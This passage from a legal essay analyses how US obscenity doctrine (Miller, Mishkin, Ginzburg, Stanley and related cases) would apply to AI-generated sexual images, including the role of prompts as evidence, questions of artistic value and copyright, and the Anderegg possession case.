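The rule on audience comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mishkin v. New York* (1966). Mishkin had published cheap paperbacks, many with drawings on their covers, about sadomasochism, fetishism and other minority tastes. New York judges convicted him for fifty of the books and sentenced him to three years in prison. He argued that some of them could not appeal to the average person's prurient interest because they would "disgust and sicken" that person.

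Justice Brennan called this an unrealistic reading of the requirement. If a publisher designs material for a clearly defined "deviant sexual group" and distributes it mainly to that group, prosecutors need only show that it appeals to the prurient interest of the group's members. The Court included gay and lesbian books in this category, which would be very hard to defend after *Lawrence*. The rule survived *Miller*, where Burger, in the text that Pressbooks reprints, applied the average-person standard only "so far as material is not aimed at a deviant group."

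Image models are good at serving narrow tastes, so prosecutors may find *Mishkin* useful. When people share an add-on file that specializes a model in one fetish, and post the results in a forum for its fans, the group is easy to define. It is harder to define when a user generates a picture for nobody else. Brennan required a specific group partly to avoid returning to *Hicklin*, which judged material by its effect on the most susceptible reader. Treating one user's private taste as a group would come close to reviving that test.

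The way someone sells a picture can also matter. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), the government had charged the publisher Ginzburg over a magazine called *Eros*, a newsletter and a short sexual autobiography. He had tried to mail *Eros* from the Pennsylvania villages of Intercourse and Blue Ball, but their post offices were too small for the job. He then sent several million circulars from Middlesex, New Jersey, promising customers a refund if postal censors stopped their copies.

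Brennan assumed that the publications might not be obscene by themselves, but held that in a close case, evidence of "pandering," meaning that the seller advertised the material for its erotic appeal, can be decisive. He reasoned that when a seller tells a buyer to expect titillation, the buyer "looks for titillation, not for saving intellectual content." He also thought that brazen advertising makes a work more offensive to people who are offended by such material.

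The trial judge found only four of the fifteen articles in *Eros* objectionable. He condemned the whole issue anyway because he thought the editors had included the others to shield those four, and the Supreme Court accepted this in light of the advertising. The autobiography shows the effect of marketing even more clearly. Its author had previously sold more than 12,000 copies through circulars to members of medical and psychiatric associations, some of whom found it useful in their work, and the government did not object. The same text became obscene when Ginzburg sold it to the public as erotica.

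*Ginzburg* is therefore an exception to the principle that jurors judge only the material. It predates *Miller*, but the Court reaffirmed in *Splawn v. California* (1977) that jurors may consider how a seller promoted a film. Under *Ginzburg*, jurors could treat Image A differently from the identical Image C, which nobody has advertised. In *Memoirs*, where the courts were not considering any particular seller's conduct, the Supreme Court opinion required judges to consider all the book's possible uses. Jurors would have to judge Image C in much the same way.

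The exception applies only in close cases. Tasteful advertising will not keep Image A from being obscene if its content is extreme enough, and crude advertising should not make it obscene if its content is mild.

### Is a prompt evidence of appeal?

Users of image models often leave a complete written record of the response they wanted each picture to arouse, which publishers rarely do. The software may save the prompt and the negative prompt, which lists things the model should keep out of the picture, and may build the file name from the prompt.

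*Mishkin* is the closest precedent for using this record in court. One of Mishkin's authors testified that Mishkin had demanded books "full of sex scenes" and that the sex "had to be very strong." Artists gave similar testimony about the covers and illustrations. Mishkin also gave his authors psychiatric works on unusual sexual behavior as source material. Brennan treated these instructions as strong proof that the books were meant to arouse a particular group, and as evidence for the separate requirement that Mishkin knew what he was selling. In *Ginzburg*, the trial judge admitted a letter to the Blue Ball postmaster, and a former writer for the newsletter testified about its editorial aims. A judge would therefore probably let jurors see the prompts behind Image A.

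A prompt may be weaker evidence than Mishkin's instructions to his writers. They wrote what he asked for, and the Court could confirm this from the books, whereas a model may ignore much of a prompt. If a user asks for something depraved and gets a picture of two people embracing, the request shows what the user wanted but cannot make the picture prurient. An innocent prompt should not protect an extreme picture either.

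Users also copy prompts from each other. Many negative prompts are stock lists of technical faults, such as blurred faces and extra fingers, and a word in a copied list may not reflect anyone's desires. If a user generated three hundred variants and kept the most extreme one, that would be better evidence of the user's desires, because the user certainly made that choice. But those desires are relevant only as a clue to the intended audience.

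The case for considering words is stronger when the audience sees them. A seller who gives Image A a lurid title, or uses its prompt as a caption, has advertised it as Ginzburg advertised *Eros*. A title that customers never see is more like a private note. Image B's gallery displays the prompts on the wall, so jurors should read them as part of the work. The prompts could help the artist by explaining what the series is about, but a prosecutor could quote the coarsest ones.

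### Pictures made for curiosity or fun

*The Disintegration of Free Speech*, by Yiyang Mei, a doctoral candidate in law, argues that AI sexual images generally lack prurient appeal. If right, this argument would make most of this evidence unnecessary. Mei starts from the rule that jurors look at a work's dominant character, not its creator's subjective intent. Mei then relies on the experimental or playful purposes of many makers, and adds that the same prompt can produce results that are incoherent, uncanny, satirical or "emotionally flat." Mei concludes that the dominant character of such material is technical exploration.

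But a purpose is a reason for making a picture, and Mei has just said that the maker's reasons are not the test. An extreme picture generated out of curiosity is still extreme. The point about strange or flat results is better because it concerns the images themselves, but it applies only to images that are strange or flat. Users tend to delete those and try again, and the maker of Image A would sell only the successful ones.

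The evidence about motives is also thin. Mei cites a 2025 study by Asher Flynn and colleagues in which people who had made sexual deepfakes without consent gave curiosity and experimentation among their motives. Those deepfakes showed real people, and their makers had an obvious reason to play down what they had done. Mei notes that some minimized the harm or called it a joke. Mei also cites a survey by the company Snap, which found that a substantial share of teenagers and young adults had come across AI sexual images, but this is little evidence of why anyone made them. Mei argues that the results are unpredictable because language models choose each word partly at random. Image models are random too, but a user can keep generating until the picture is right.

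The argument does work for some individual images. *Ginzburg* makes the setting relevant in close cases, and defendants as well as prosecutors should be able to rely on it. If someone posts an odd sexual image on a forum where developers compare the failures of different models, the audience and presentation suggest technical interest, much as the doctors' mailing list did for the autobiography. An obvious parody may also lack prurient appeal for similar reasons. There could well be many such examples, but they do not show that AI sexual images as a class lack prurient appeal.

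Mei also overlooks a stronger defense for Image A when contrasting these purposes with sexual gratification. Under *Brockett*, a picture made purely for gratification is not prurient if the desire it arouses is ordinary. The seller of Image A can admit that subscribers want to be aroused and argue that their desire is not shameful or morbid.

### Which conduct counts as patently offensive?

A picture can be patently offensive in the legal sense only if it shows sexual conduct that the governing law specifically defines. A state can define that conduct in its statute, or its courts can define it by interpreting the statute. Federal obscenity statutes use general words such as "lewd" and "filthy," but the Supreme Court has said it would read them in line with *Miller*. Burger's examples in *Miller* of sexual conduct that a law could define were actual or simulated sexual acts, masturbation,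 excretory functions and lewd exhibition of the genitals.

Calvert points out that the patent offensiveness part of the test, unlike the other two, does not mention the work as a whole. One explicit print could therefore satisfy it even in an otherwise tame series. The artist behind Image B could still rely on the whole series when arguing about prurience and value.

The Court enforced the limit on conduct in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, the case about the film *Carnal Knowledge*. Viewers could tell that characters were having sex, but the camera did not focus on the actors' bodies at those moments or show their genitals. The film's occasional nude scenes were not enough to make it obscene. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a picture of a woman with a bare midriff could never be obscene, even if a properly instructed jury unanimously thought it was.

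*Jenkins* puts much AI output outside the test. A generated image of a nude person standing or lying down is lawful for adults, no matter how many people in the county dislike it. An image that implies a sexual act outside the frame should be lawful too. The prompt does not change this, because Rehnquist judged the film by what appeared on screen. If a user asks for an explicit act and the model produces a nude portrait, the image does not show the listed conduct.

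### Realistic and impossible pictures

The convictions over cartoons show that a picture need not be realistic to be obscene. Realism might still affect how offensive a picture seems.

A photorealistic picture usually shows more detail than a drawing, and after *Jenkins* what the viewer can see matters. Some viewers will also mistake it for a photograph and be upset at the thought that somebody went through the scene, but jurors at the trial of Image A's maker would know that nobody did. Realism can also make a picture less shocking. If Image A shows a familiar act between adults, it will look like ordinary pornography, and a crude drawing of something bizarre may well offend jurors more.

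These are guesses about jurors. An experiment could test them cheaply by showing people the same scene as a photograph, a labeled AI image and a drawing. Until someone runs one, the safest approach is for jurors to consider the detail that realism adds and ignore the false belief it may create.

AI-generated images can also show acts that no human body could perform. A defense lawyer could argue that such a picture falls outside the law's list, since nobody can simulate an act that does not exist. That argument is probably too narrow. Rehnquist asked in *Jenkins* whether anything in the film was "sufficiently similar" to Burger's examples, so an impossible variation on a listed act may still count. *Mishkin* also quotes New York's highest court saying that obscene material "smacks, at times, of fantasy and unreality," which suggests that those judges saw unreality as a sign of obscenity.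 A grotesque picture that contains no sexual conduct falls outside *Miller*, which confines obscenity to sexual conduct.

Showing something impossible could make a picture more offensive, because it goes beyond anything the community has had the chance to accept, or less offensive, because viewers treat it as a cartoon. A jury would have to look at the picture to decide. Impossible details are more likely to help the defendant when they are accidental. If a model adds a third arm by mistake, the picture may repel the average person without arousing any interest in sex. Mishkin made a similar argument and lost because he had designed his books for people who did not find them repellent, but hardly anyone designs a picture around a rendering error.

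### Images A and B before a jury

Suppose Image A clearly shows an act on Burger's list. Jurors would judge the picture, or the set in which its maker sells it, and *Jenkins* would not stop them from finding it patently offensive. The prosecutor would have more trouble proving that it is both offensive by the community's standards and prurient. If it shows ordinary sex between two invented adults, the defense has a much stronger argument on prurience, and the advertising is evidence only that customers expected to be aroused. A conviction would be possible in a strict district but surprising in most places. If Image A shows something degrading or violent, and its maker markets it to people who seek that out, *Mishkin* and *Ginzburg* both help the prosecutor, and the risk of conviction is much higher.

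Image B should survive if jurors see the entire series. The print may be as explicit as Image A, and some jurors may find it patently offensive, but its dominant theme in the gallery is what a machine has learned about bodies. If the text looks like an afterthought, for example because the artist wrote it after the police called or sold the prints separately on a pornography site, a prosecutor could use the sham exception and *Ginzburg* to argue that jurors should ignore the text and judge the picture as they would Image A.

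## Can an image made by a model have serious value?

Even if jurors found every print in Image B's gallery prurient and patently offensive, they would have to acquit the artist if the series had serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This third part of the Miller test is the main safeguard for work most people dislike, because such work tends to do badly on the two parts that depend on community standards.

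Burger wrote in *Miller* that the First Amendment protects works of serious value whether or not "the government or a majority of the people" approve of their ideas. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Pope v. Illinois*, quoted the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who thought it obvious that neither *Ulysses* nor *Lady Chatterley's Lover* would have literary appeal for most people. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which struck down much of an early federal law against indecent material online, the Supreme Court added that the value requirement lets appeal judges set a "national floor." A picture above that floor is lawful in every state, which matters to anyone who publishes nationwide.

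### Reasonable people and soup cans

In *Pope*, Illinois warned the U.S. Supreme Court that jurors would not know how to judge value without a community to consult. Justice White, who chose the reasonable-person standard instead, replied that jurors had applied a "reasonable man" standard in accident cases for generations. Illinois also argued that the two standards were equivalent. White disagreed, because a juror told to apply community standards might feel bound by local opinion even if a reasonable person would see the work differently.

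The comparison with accident cases is weak because most reasonable people agree on roughly how fast to drive past a school, but they often disagree about art. Stevens objected that White's standard does not tell jurors what to do when some reasonable people see value in a work and others see none. Jurors might decide that the majority is more reasonable. He would have protected any work in which some reasonable people could find value. Justice Blackmun, who joined this part of White's opinion, thought the standard already protected a work if a minority of reasonable people valued it.

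Justice Scalia also joined White on this point, because he thought the standard was faithful to *Miller* and nobody had asked the Court to reconsider that case. But he did not believe anyone could apply it objectively to literature or art. He wrote that accomplished people had "found literature in Dada, and art in the replication of a soup can." Dada was an early twentieth-century movement that made art out of nonsense and ordinary objects, and the soup can was Andy Warhol's. Scalia thought the law would need a "man of tolerably good taste" instead of a reasonable one, and that accurate decisions were impossible "in the cases that matter." He liked Stevens's alternative even less, because he thought taste was so unpredictable that a reasonable person could always find value in a work, and so no work would ever be obscene.

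Court decisions on the Swedish film *I Am Curious (Yellow)*, which mixed explicit sex with left-wing politics, support his doubts. According to *Do You Know It When You See It?*, courts found it obscene in about half the places where it played, even under the lenient test that preceded *Miller*. Maryland's highest court thought the film's intellectual atmosphere was "strained and contrived," a disguise to get obscenity past the censors. The Second Circuit, after hearing from film critics and other experts, ruled that the film was not obscene. Its judges were satisfied that the film presented ideas and tried to present them artistically, and they declined to say whether it succeeded as art.

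Scalia's argument is strongest for artistic value. Political or scientific value depends less on taste, since a witness can often point to the official a work criticizes or the fact it records. Even for art, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, so jurors who cannot tell whether Image B is serious art should acquit.

### The quotation on the flyleaf

The rule that a token gesture toward culture does not redeem a work comes from *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972). John Kois published an underground newspaper in Milwaukee, and Wisconsin convicted him twice, once over photographs that accompanied a news article and once over a poem about sex. The Supreme Court reversed both convictions. The newspaper had printed the poem among others, and the justices thought it had "some of the earmarks of an attempt at serious art," though they accepted that many readers would think the poet had failed.

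In *Miller*, Burger repeated the same opinion's remark about a Voltaire quotation on the flyleaf. A bad poem can count toward serious value because it is part of what the writer was attempting, while the Voltaire quotation has no connection to the rest of the book.

This distinction will matter more for AI images because a seller can easily have a language model write a page of plausible art theory for every picture in a feed. Jurors should therefore give little weight to the quality of the accompanying text and look for a connection between its content and the picture. If the text beside Image B describes a particular distortion that the model repeats in body after body, a visitor can check the print for it. Generic paragraphs about desire in the digital age would fit any explicit picture, including Image A.

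### How lawyers prove value

The best-known trial over artistic value took place in Cincinnati in 1990. A grand jury indicted the Contemporary Arts Center and its director, Dennis Barrie, over seven of the roughly 175 Robert Mapplethorpe photographs the center was showing. The obscenity charges concerned five photographs of men in sadomasochistic acts. The charges over the other two came under an Ohio law on nude pictures of children.

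The judge refused to let jurors treat the whole exhibition as the work, which should have made a conviction easier. The defense called museum directors and curators, who explained why they considered the photographs art and discussed their composition and lighting. The prosecution relied mostly on the pictures. Its main expert was a communications researcher who campaigned against pornography and had no standing in the art world.

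The jury acquitted on every charge. Jurors later told reporters that they thought the pictures were lewd and had little trouble finding the first two parts of the test met, but could not say that the photographs lacked artistic value after so many experts had testified that they had it. The acquittal therefore depended on the third part alone, since the first two offered the defendants very little protection in a conservative city.

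That same month, a Florida jury acquitted members of the rap group 2 Live Crew over a concert. Their lawyer, Bruce Rogow, saw political value in the performance. The Los Angeles Times' *Jurors Acquit 2 Live Crew in Obscenity Case* recounts that one of the rappers had led the audience in chants cursing the local sheriff and the state's governor.

The group had already lost a civil case over an album. The Broward County sheriff's office had been discouraging record stores from selling it, and the group asked a federal judge to declare that it was not obscene. He ruled that it was obscene. The appeal, the Eleventh Circuit's *Luke Records, Inc. v. Navarro* (1992), depended on the evidence. The sheriff had submitted only a tape of the album. The group had called a psychologist, two music critics and Carlton Long, a political scientist. Long identified three African American oral traditions in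 the lyrics, including call and response and the ritual exchange of insults known as "the dozens," and said that some passages had political significance.

The trial judge had relied on his own knowledge, having lived in the county since 1958 and viewed dozens, if not hundreds, of allegedly obscene items as a state judge. The appeals judges assumed that this was enough for the first two parts of the test, but the record contained no evidence that he had the artistic or literary knowledge to decide the third. They reversed, rejecting the idea that he could find a lack of serious artistic value "simply by listening."

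*Luke Records* offers less protection than it may seem to. A judge decided the case without a jury, and the sheriff did not rebut the group's experts. In *Paris Adult Theatre*, the Supreme Court said that prosecutors need not call experts when the films themselves are in evidence. If the defense offers no witness, jurors may well convict on the picture alone. Expert testimony does not guarantee an acquittal either. Jesus Castillo, the comic-shop manager, was convicted even though experts testified in his defense.

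Museums can easily find people to testify for them, but someone who posts AI images under a pseudonym has no curator and may not know a critic who would take the work seriously.

### When nobody drew the picture

A prosecutor could argue that experts are irrelevant for AI images because a picture has artistic value only if a person meant something by it. On this view, a picture generated from random noise and billions of numbers is closer to a sunset, which is beautiful but not art, than to a Mapplethorpe photograph.

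Some of the case law supports this. *Kois* refers to an "attempt" at serious art, and the Second Circuit considered what the makers of *I Am Curious (Yellow)* were trying to do. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, goes further and argues that a generative model's output is not protected speech, because nobody communicates through it. If he is right, a legislature could restrict AI-generated sexual images without relying on obscenity law, and courts would rarely consider their value.

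The opposing view is that value lies in the work and in what people can get from it. Burger's wording fits this view better, since the Miller test concerns whether the *work* lacks value and does not mention its maker. A medical scan or a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera can have scientific value although nobody composed it. *Fanny Hill* is an even better example, because part of the case for protecting it in 1966 was its historical interest, which John Cleland could not have intended when he wrote it in the 1740s. Sunstein (2024) makes a related point about speech in general in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, arguing that although an AI system has no rights of its own, limits on what it produces may still violate the rights of the people who would see or read the result.

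The second view is more convincing, and it has a practical advantage. A clinic might, for example, generate explicit pictures to teach patients about sexual health so that nobody has to pose. Those pictures have educational value even if little artistic thought went into them.

Human purpose is still useful as evidence, because an artist who can explain what a picture is for helps jurors know what to look for in it. Almost every AI image has a person behind it who typed a prompt, picked a result and published it. The two views therefore lead to different results mainly when software does all of this by itself, as on a website that generates explicit pictures and posts them without anyone looking. Those pictures cannot have artistic value under the first view, while under the second a critic could in theory find some, though a jury would probably need a lot of persuading.

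### Why copyright does not settle the question

Whether an AI image has serious value is a separate legal question from whether the person who made it can claim copyright in it. That person may be unable to, and a prosecutor might confuse the two questions by telling jurors that a picture without an author can hardly be serious art.

The leading case on authorship is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and listed his software, the "Creativity Machine," as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court agreed that an author must be human, relying on the text of the Copyright Act. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, passes to a widow or widower, and requires a signature to transfer. Machines have no lifespans, spouses or signatures in this sense,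 and they "do not intend anything."

None of these reasons concerns the quality of the picture. The court also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author, and stressed that people can own copyright in work they make with AI. It did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had not raised that argument in time. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

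Courts deciding copyright cases have deliberately avoided judging merit. In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing* (1903), a dispute over circus posters, Justice Holmes wrote that it would be dangerous for "persons trained only to the law" to judge the worth of pictures. A dull snapshot therefore gets copyright as easily as a masterpiece. Obscene works may qualify too. The Fifth Circuit held in 1979 that the owners of a pornographic film could sue for infringement whether or not it was obscene, although the Center for Art Law's *Copyrightability of Obscene Works* (2021) describes the question as still unanswered. It adds that copyright registrars are not trained to decide what counts as art, and neither are most jurors.

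Jason Allen's image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* shows that authorship and serious value are separate questions. Allen made it with the image model Midjourney and won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to the magazine BluPrint, the judges had not known that it was AI-generated but said it would have won anyway. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his motion, where he points out that the work "literally won a state art competition." The prize is a poor argument for authorship because it doesn't show who made the creative choices, but it would be excellent evidence of value in an obscenity trial. His case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

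The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* raises the possibility of using the Copyright Office's approach to decide when the First Amendment protects machine output. The idea has some appeal for the essay's main example, software that campaigns against politicians with almost no human direction. It would work badly as a test of value, because a prize-winning picture could fail it while a crude one that somebody had edited by hand could pass.

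### Selecting, editing and generating by the thousand

The Copyright Office's work is more useful as a guide to what people contribute to AI images. Its 2025 report concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, but that people can own what they add through creative selection, arrangement or modification (New York State Bar Association, *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*). In February 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had repeatedly regenerated parts of an image and chosen among the results. Nobody can register the generated material itself, but an arrangement of it can qualify as a compilation (*U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, 2025).

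These contributions can also give an image artistic value. Selection has counted as an artistic act since at least 1917, when Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*. The work's artistic value does not come from how the urinal was made. An artist who generates three hundred images of bodies and exhibits the twelve in which the model made the same mistake has done something comparable, and may have put more thought into the choice than many photographers do.

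Context can add value too. *Do You Know It When You See It?* recounts its author's memory of a college class on feminist avant-garde cinema that was watching a film made up entirely of anatomical close-ups. Another student, who wandered in without the context of the course, told his friends on the way out that the class was watching porn.

Choosing one image from many does not by itself give that image serious value, though. The maker of Image A did the same, presumably picking the one most likely to please subscribers. An expert would have to explain what the choice achieved besides arousal.

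Prosecutors will probably argue that posting images in large numbers suggests they lack serious value. If someone posts ten thousand explicit pictures a month, jurors can reasonably doubt that anyone considered each one, and the ten-thousandth variation on a scene is unlikely to contain a new idea. This is fair evidence against a feed that nobody edits, but much weaker evidence against a single picture, because photographers also take hundreds of frames to get one they keep, and value does not depend on how long a work took to make. An artist might even exhibit the whole batch, making the repetition part of the work.

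Technical polish is becoming weaker evidence for the defense. Experts at the Cincinnati trial could praise Mapplethorpe's control of light and form because it was rare. Image models produce flattering light and balanced composition by default, so the same praise would apply to nearly all AI-generated pornography. Reasonable people may decide that such competence, whether it comes from a person or a model, does not amount to serious artistic value.

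### Art that refuses to be serious

In *Post-Modern Art and the Death of Obscenity Law* (1990), Amy Adler, now a law professor at New York University, argued that the Miller test's requirement of "serious" value rests on an older idea of art as earnest, original and clearly separate from popular culture. Artists were already attacking that idea when the Court adopted the test. Some copied other people's pictures or made work that looked exactly like pornography, and their refusal to be serious was the point. Jurors who look for seriousness will miss what is valuable in such work. Adler concluded that the law could not protect this kind of art without also protecting obscenity.

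The Mapplethorpe acquittal came later the same year, but it does not refute her argument, because his photographs were formal and beautifully printed, and the experts could defend them in traditional terms. A harder case would be an artist who sells generated pornography on an ordinary subscription site under an invented studio name, with no explanation, and considers the project a comment on artificial desire. The subscribers would receive exactly what the customers of Image A receive. At trial, the artist's account would sound like a Voltaire quotation put on the flyleaf to redeem an obscene book.

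Adler is right about this artist, who would probably lose. How much that matters depends on how many artists refuse to explain their work to their audience. Most exhibit somewhere, write about their work or talk to critics, and a defense lawyer can use all of it. Prosecutors have also largely left museums alone since 1990. Still, the protection favors artists who can explain themselves in terms a jury respects, and someone working alone with an open-weight model may be bad at that.

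### What automated filters do to art

Long before a jury considers an image's value, software has usually classified it by a cruder test. Image services and social networks use classifiers that label pictures "safe" or "unsafe" based on nudity or explicit content, regardless of merit.

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three publicly available classifiers on three sets of images: 143 contemporary works showing nudity that social networks had removed and artists had supplied to the campaign group Don't Delete Art, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers labeled unsafe.

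| Classifier | Removed artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The classifier that flagged the least art also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was more permissive overall and no better at telling the two apart. All three classifiers agreed on only 60 of the 143 removed works. Two of the classifiers wrongly flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones.

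The researchers counted every artwork as safe, so the error rates depend on their view that platforms should not censor artistic nudity. The removed works were also an unusually hard sample. Even so, a filter that flags a third of the nudes in an art collection is poor at recognizing art. Riccio and colleagues got significantly better results from a model that processes text as well as images, and newer systems of that kind have probably improved further.

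A classifier's score would be bad evidence in an obscenity trial because it measures something close to nudity, which is not obscene by itself, and cannot take account of a print's display in a gallery. But filters can keep work from reaching an audience. If a hosted service blocks the pictures that Image B's artist needs, the artist has to switch to an open-weight model. If social networks then remove the results, fewer critics will see the series and be able to testify for it.

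### The value of Images A and B

Image A almost certainly lacks serious value in the legal sense. Its seller could argue that it gives pleasure without exploiting a performer. That is a reasonable moral defense, but it does not fit any of the four kinds of value that *Miller* lists. Gerard Damiano, who directed *Deep Throat*, once asked why pornography could not have social merit in itself. That argument had a chance under the more lenient *Memoirs* test, and a jury in Binghamton, New York, did find redeeming social value in his film. *Miller* left little room for it. The seller would have to win on prurience or offensiveness, or find an expert who can say something about Image A that does not apply equally to similar pictures.

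Image B has a strong claim to artistic value, and perhaps some scientific value too, because the series documents how a model represents bodies. An expert could discuss the artist's choice of prints and the displayed prompts at length, and under *Pope* it should not matter if most visitors dislike the result. The artist could best prepare by keeping the rejected pictures and any notes on why they were rejected, since these would show jurors that the artist had this explanation before the police got involved.

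## What can be punished once an AI image is found obscene?

A jury's finding that Image A is obscene would not be enough to convict anyone. A conviction also requires that a person knew what the picture showed and sold it, sent it or did something else that a statute forbids. This matters most for Image C, the identical picture that its maker generated on a home computer and never shared.

### The right to keep obscene pictures at home

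In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene matter, although it assumed that his films were obscene. Officers searching his Georgia home for evidence of illegal bookmaking had found three reels of film in a desk drawer, watched them on his projector, and arrested him. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a state may not tell a man what to read or watch alone at home.

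Georgia argued that it could protect Stanley's mind from the effects of obscenity. Marshall replied that governments have no power to control private thoughts. Georgia also said it had to ban possession because distribution was hard to prove. Marshall doubted that it was, and thought the ban would be unjustified even if it were.

The right to keep obscene films does not include a right to supply or transport them. Norman Reidel had advertised a booklet to adults by mail and sent one to a postal inspector. A federal trial judge accepted his argument that if people may keep obscene material, somebody must be allowed to supply it, but the Supreme Court rejected it in *United States v. Reidel* (1971). The government charged George Orito with taking 83 reels of film on commercial flights from San Francisco to Milwaukee. In *United States v. Orito* (1973), the Court held that Congress may ban such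 trips even if the traveler wants the films only for himself. On the same day, in *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels of Film*, it let customs officers seize films that a man was bringing home from Mexico, also supposedly for his own use.

As these rulings allow, federal law bans mailing obscene material and transporting or receiving it in interstate or foreign commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Obscenity and Indecency*. A person therefore can't be punished for keeping an obscene film at home, but almost every way of getting it there is a crime.

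Justice Hugo Black thought this made the right absurd. Dissenting in another customs case in 1971, he predicted that *Stanley* might survive only for a man who "writes salacious books in his attic, prints them in his basement" and reads them in his living room. The maker of Image C does nearly the same thing by creating and viewing the image on a single machine.

The Court has made one exception to the right to possess obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's home. Justice White wrote that Ohio was trying to destroy the market for such pictures to protect the children in them, not to regulate the owner's mind, as Georgia had tried to do in *Stanley v. Georgia*. He added that a ban on possession would encourage owners to get rid of pictures that recorded abuse.

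Even when the victims are real, a ban on merely possessing sexual images of children takes some work to justify. Cavedon (2026) concludes that people who think criminal law should generally punish violations of rights can support the ban, but only after "a trip to liberalism's outer limits and beyond." If the child does not exist, there is no victim and no record of abuse to destroy.

### The charges against Steven Anderegg

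In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram account that had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor, and investigators traced it to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin. The government alleges that he installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it produce explicit anatomy, and used prompts and negative prompts to generate photorealistic images of young children in sexually explicit conduct. The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them depicting child sexual abuse. The Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* adds that he allegedly explained his method to a 15-year-old boy and sent him several images, though no jury has weighed any of these allegations.

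The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), has four counts. The third is under a statute that prohibits giving obscene material to children under 16, and the others are under Section 1466A.

| Count | Alleged conduct | Dates charged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing obscene images of minors | October 20 to December 28, 2023 | Pending |
| 2 | Distributing an obscene image of a minor | October 7, 2023 | Pending |
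| 3 | Transferring obscene material to a child under 16 | October 7, 2023 | Pending |
| 4 | Possessing obscene images of minors | October 20, 2023, to February 22, 2024 | Dismissed |

Conviction on all four counts would carry a minimum of five years in prison and a maximum of 70. The possession count adds at most 20 years to the maximum and nothing to the minimum, so Anderegg still faces most of the possible punishment despite winning on that count.

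Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession count in February 2025 but rejected Anderegg's claim that he also had a right to produce obscene images at home. According to Pfefferkorn's account in Tech Policy Press, Peterson reasoned that *Stanley* does not mention production and that the Supreme Court had recognized no such right in the 55 years since. The government appealed the dismissal. Anderegg could not yet appeal the rest of the decision because defendants normally have to wait for a final judgment, so the higher court considered only possession.

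### Why the government lost the appeal

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (No. 25-1354), a unanimous Seventh Circuit panel upheld the dismissal on August 25, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Lee. The government had narrowed the case by conceding that the charged images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one, so *Osborne* did not directly apply. It also said at oral argument that it would prove the possession count solely by showing that Anderegg had the images at home, which made it difficult to use the cases about mail, flights and customs.

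Section 1466A applies only if the picture, or something used to make it, has moved in interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that the computer had traveled and that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, and they argued that this took him outside *Stanley*. Lee answered that Congress includes such requirements to establish its power to legislate, and that they usually have nothing to do with why the conduct is wrong. Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, as has nearly everything in an ordinary house, which is why Peterson had thought the argument would leave *Stanley* with no practical effect.

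The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, citing a sentence in *United States v. Williams* (2008) where the Supreme Court said that governments may not criminalize mere possession of "obscene material involving adults." Lee thought this sentence only summarized the familiar difference between *Stanley* and *Osborne*. He wrote that *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

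The remaining question was whether obscene virtual CSAM should count as CSAM or as ordinary obscenity. A footnote in *Stanley* says compelling reasons might sometimes override the right to possess certain materials, and the government offered four: grooming, encouragement of abuse, the market for real images and the difficulty of proof. The Supreme Court had rejected all of them in *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. The full opinion in the later case, which LAW.co reprints, compares the government's brief in *Free Speech Coalition* with its 2025 brief and finds the same claims about seducing children. The 2002 decision had left room for evidence of a stronger connection with abuse, but the government supplied none.

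The government's one new point was that Justice Kennedy's replies in 2002 had assumed the pictures were lawful, while this charge required proof of obscenity. Lee replied only that the government's justifications had not changed. A passage he quotes from *Reidel* offers a better answer, because it says the right to have such material at home does not depend on whether it is obscene. If so, keeping the images at home was lawful, and Kennedy's replies apply.

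Lee followed the precedents with open reluctance. In a concurrence that Judge Kolar joined but Judge Pryor did not, he asked the Supreme Court for guidance on virtual CSAM "if an appropriate case should arise." He quoted Justice O'Connor's 2002 warning that advancing technology would soon make the bans on real images all but impossible to enforce. He also thought the record in this case was too thin to evaluate the newer arguments, including the one about training data. A prosecutor who wants the Court to change the law might therefore do better with a case that includes evidence that synthetic images kept investigators from identifying real children.

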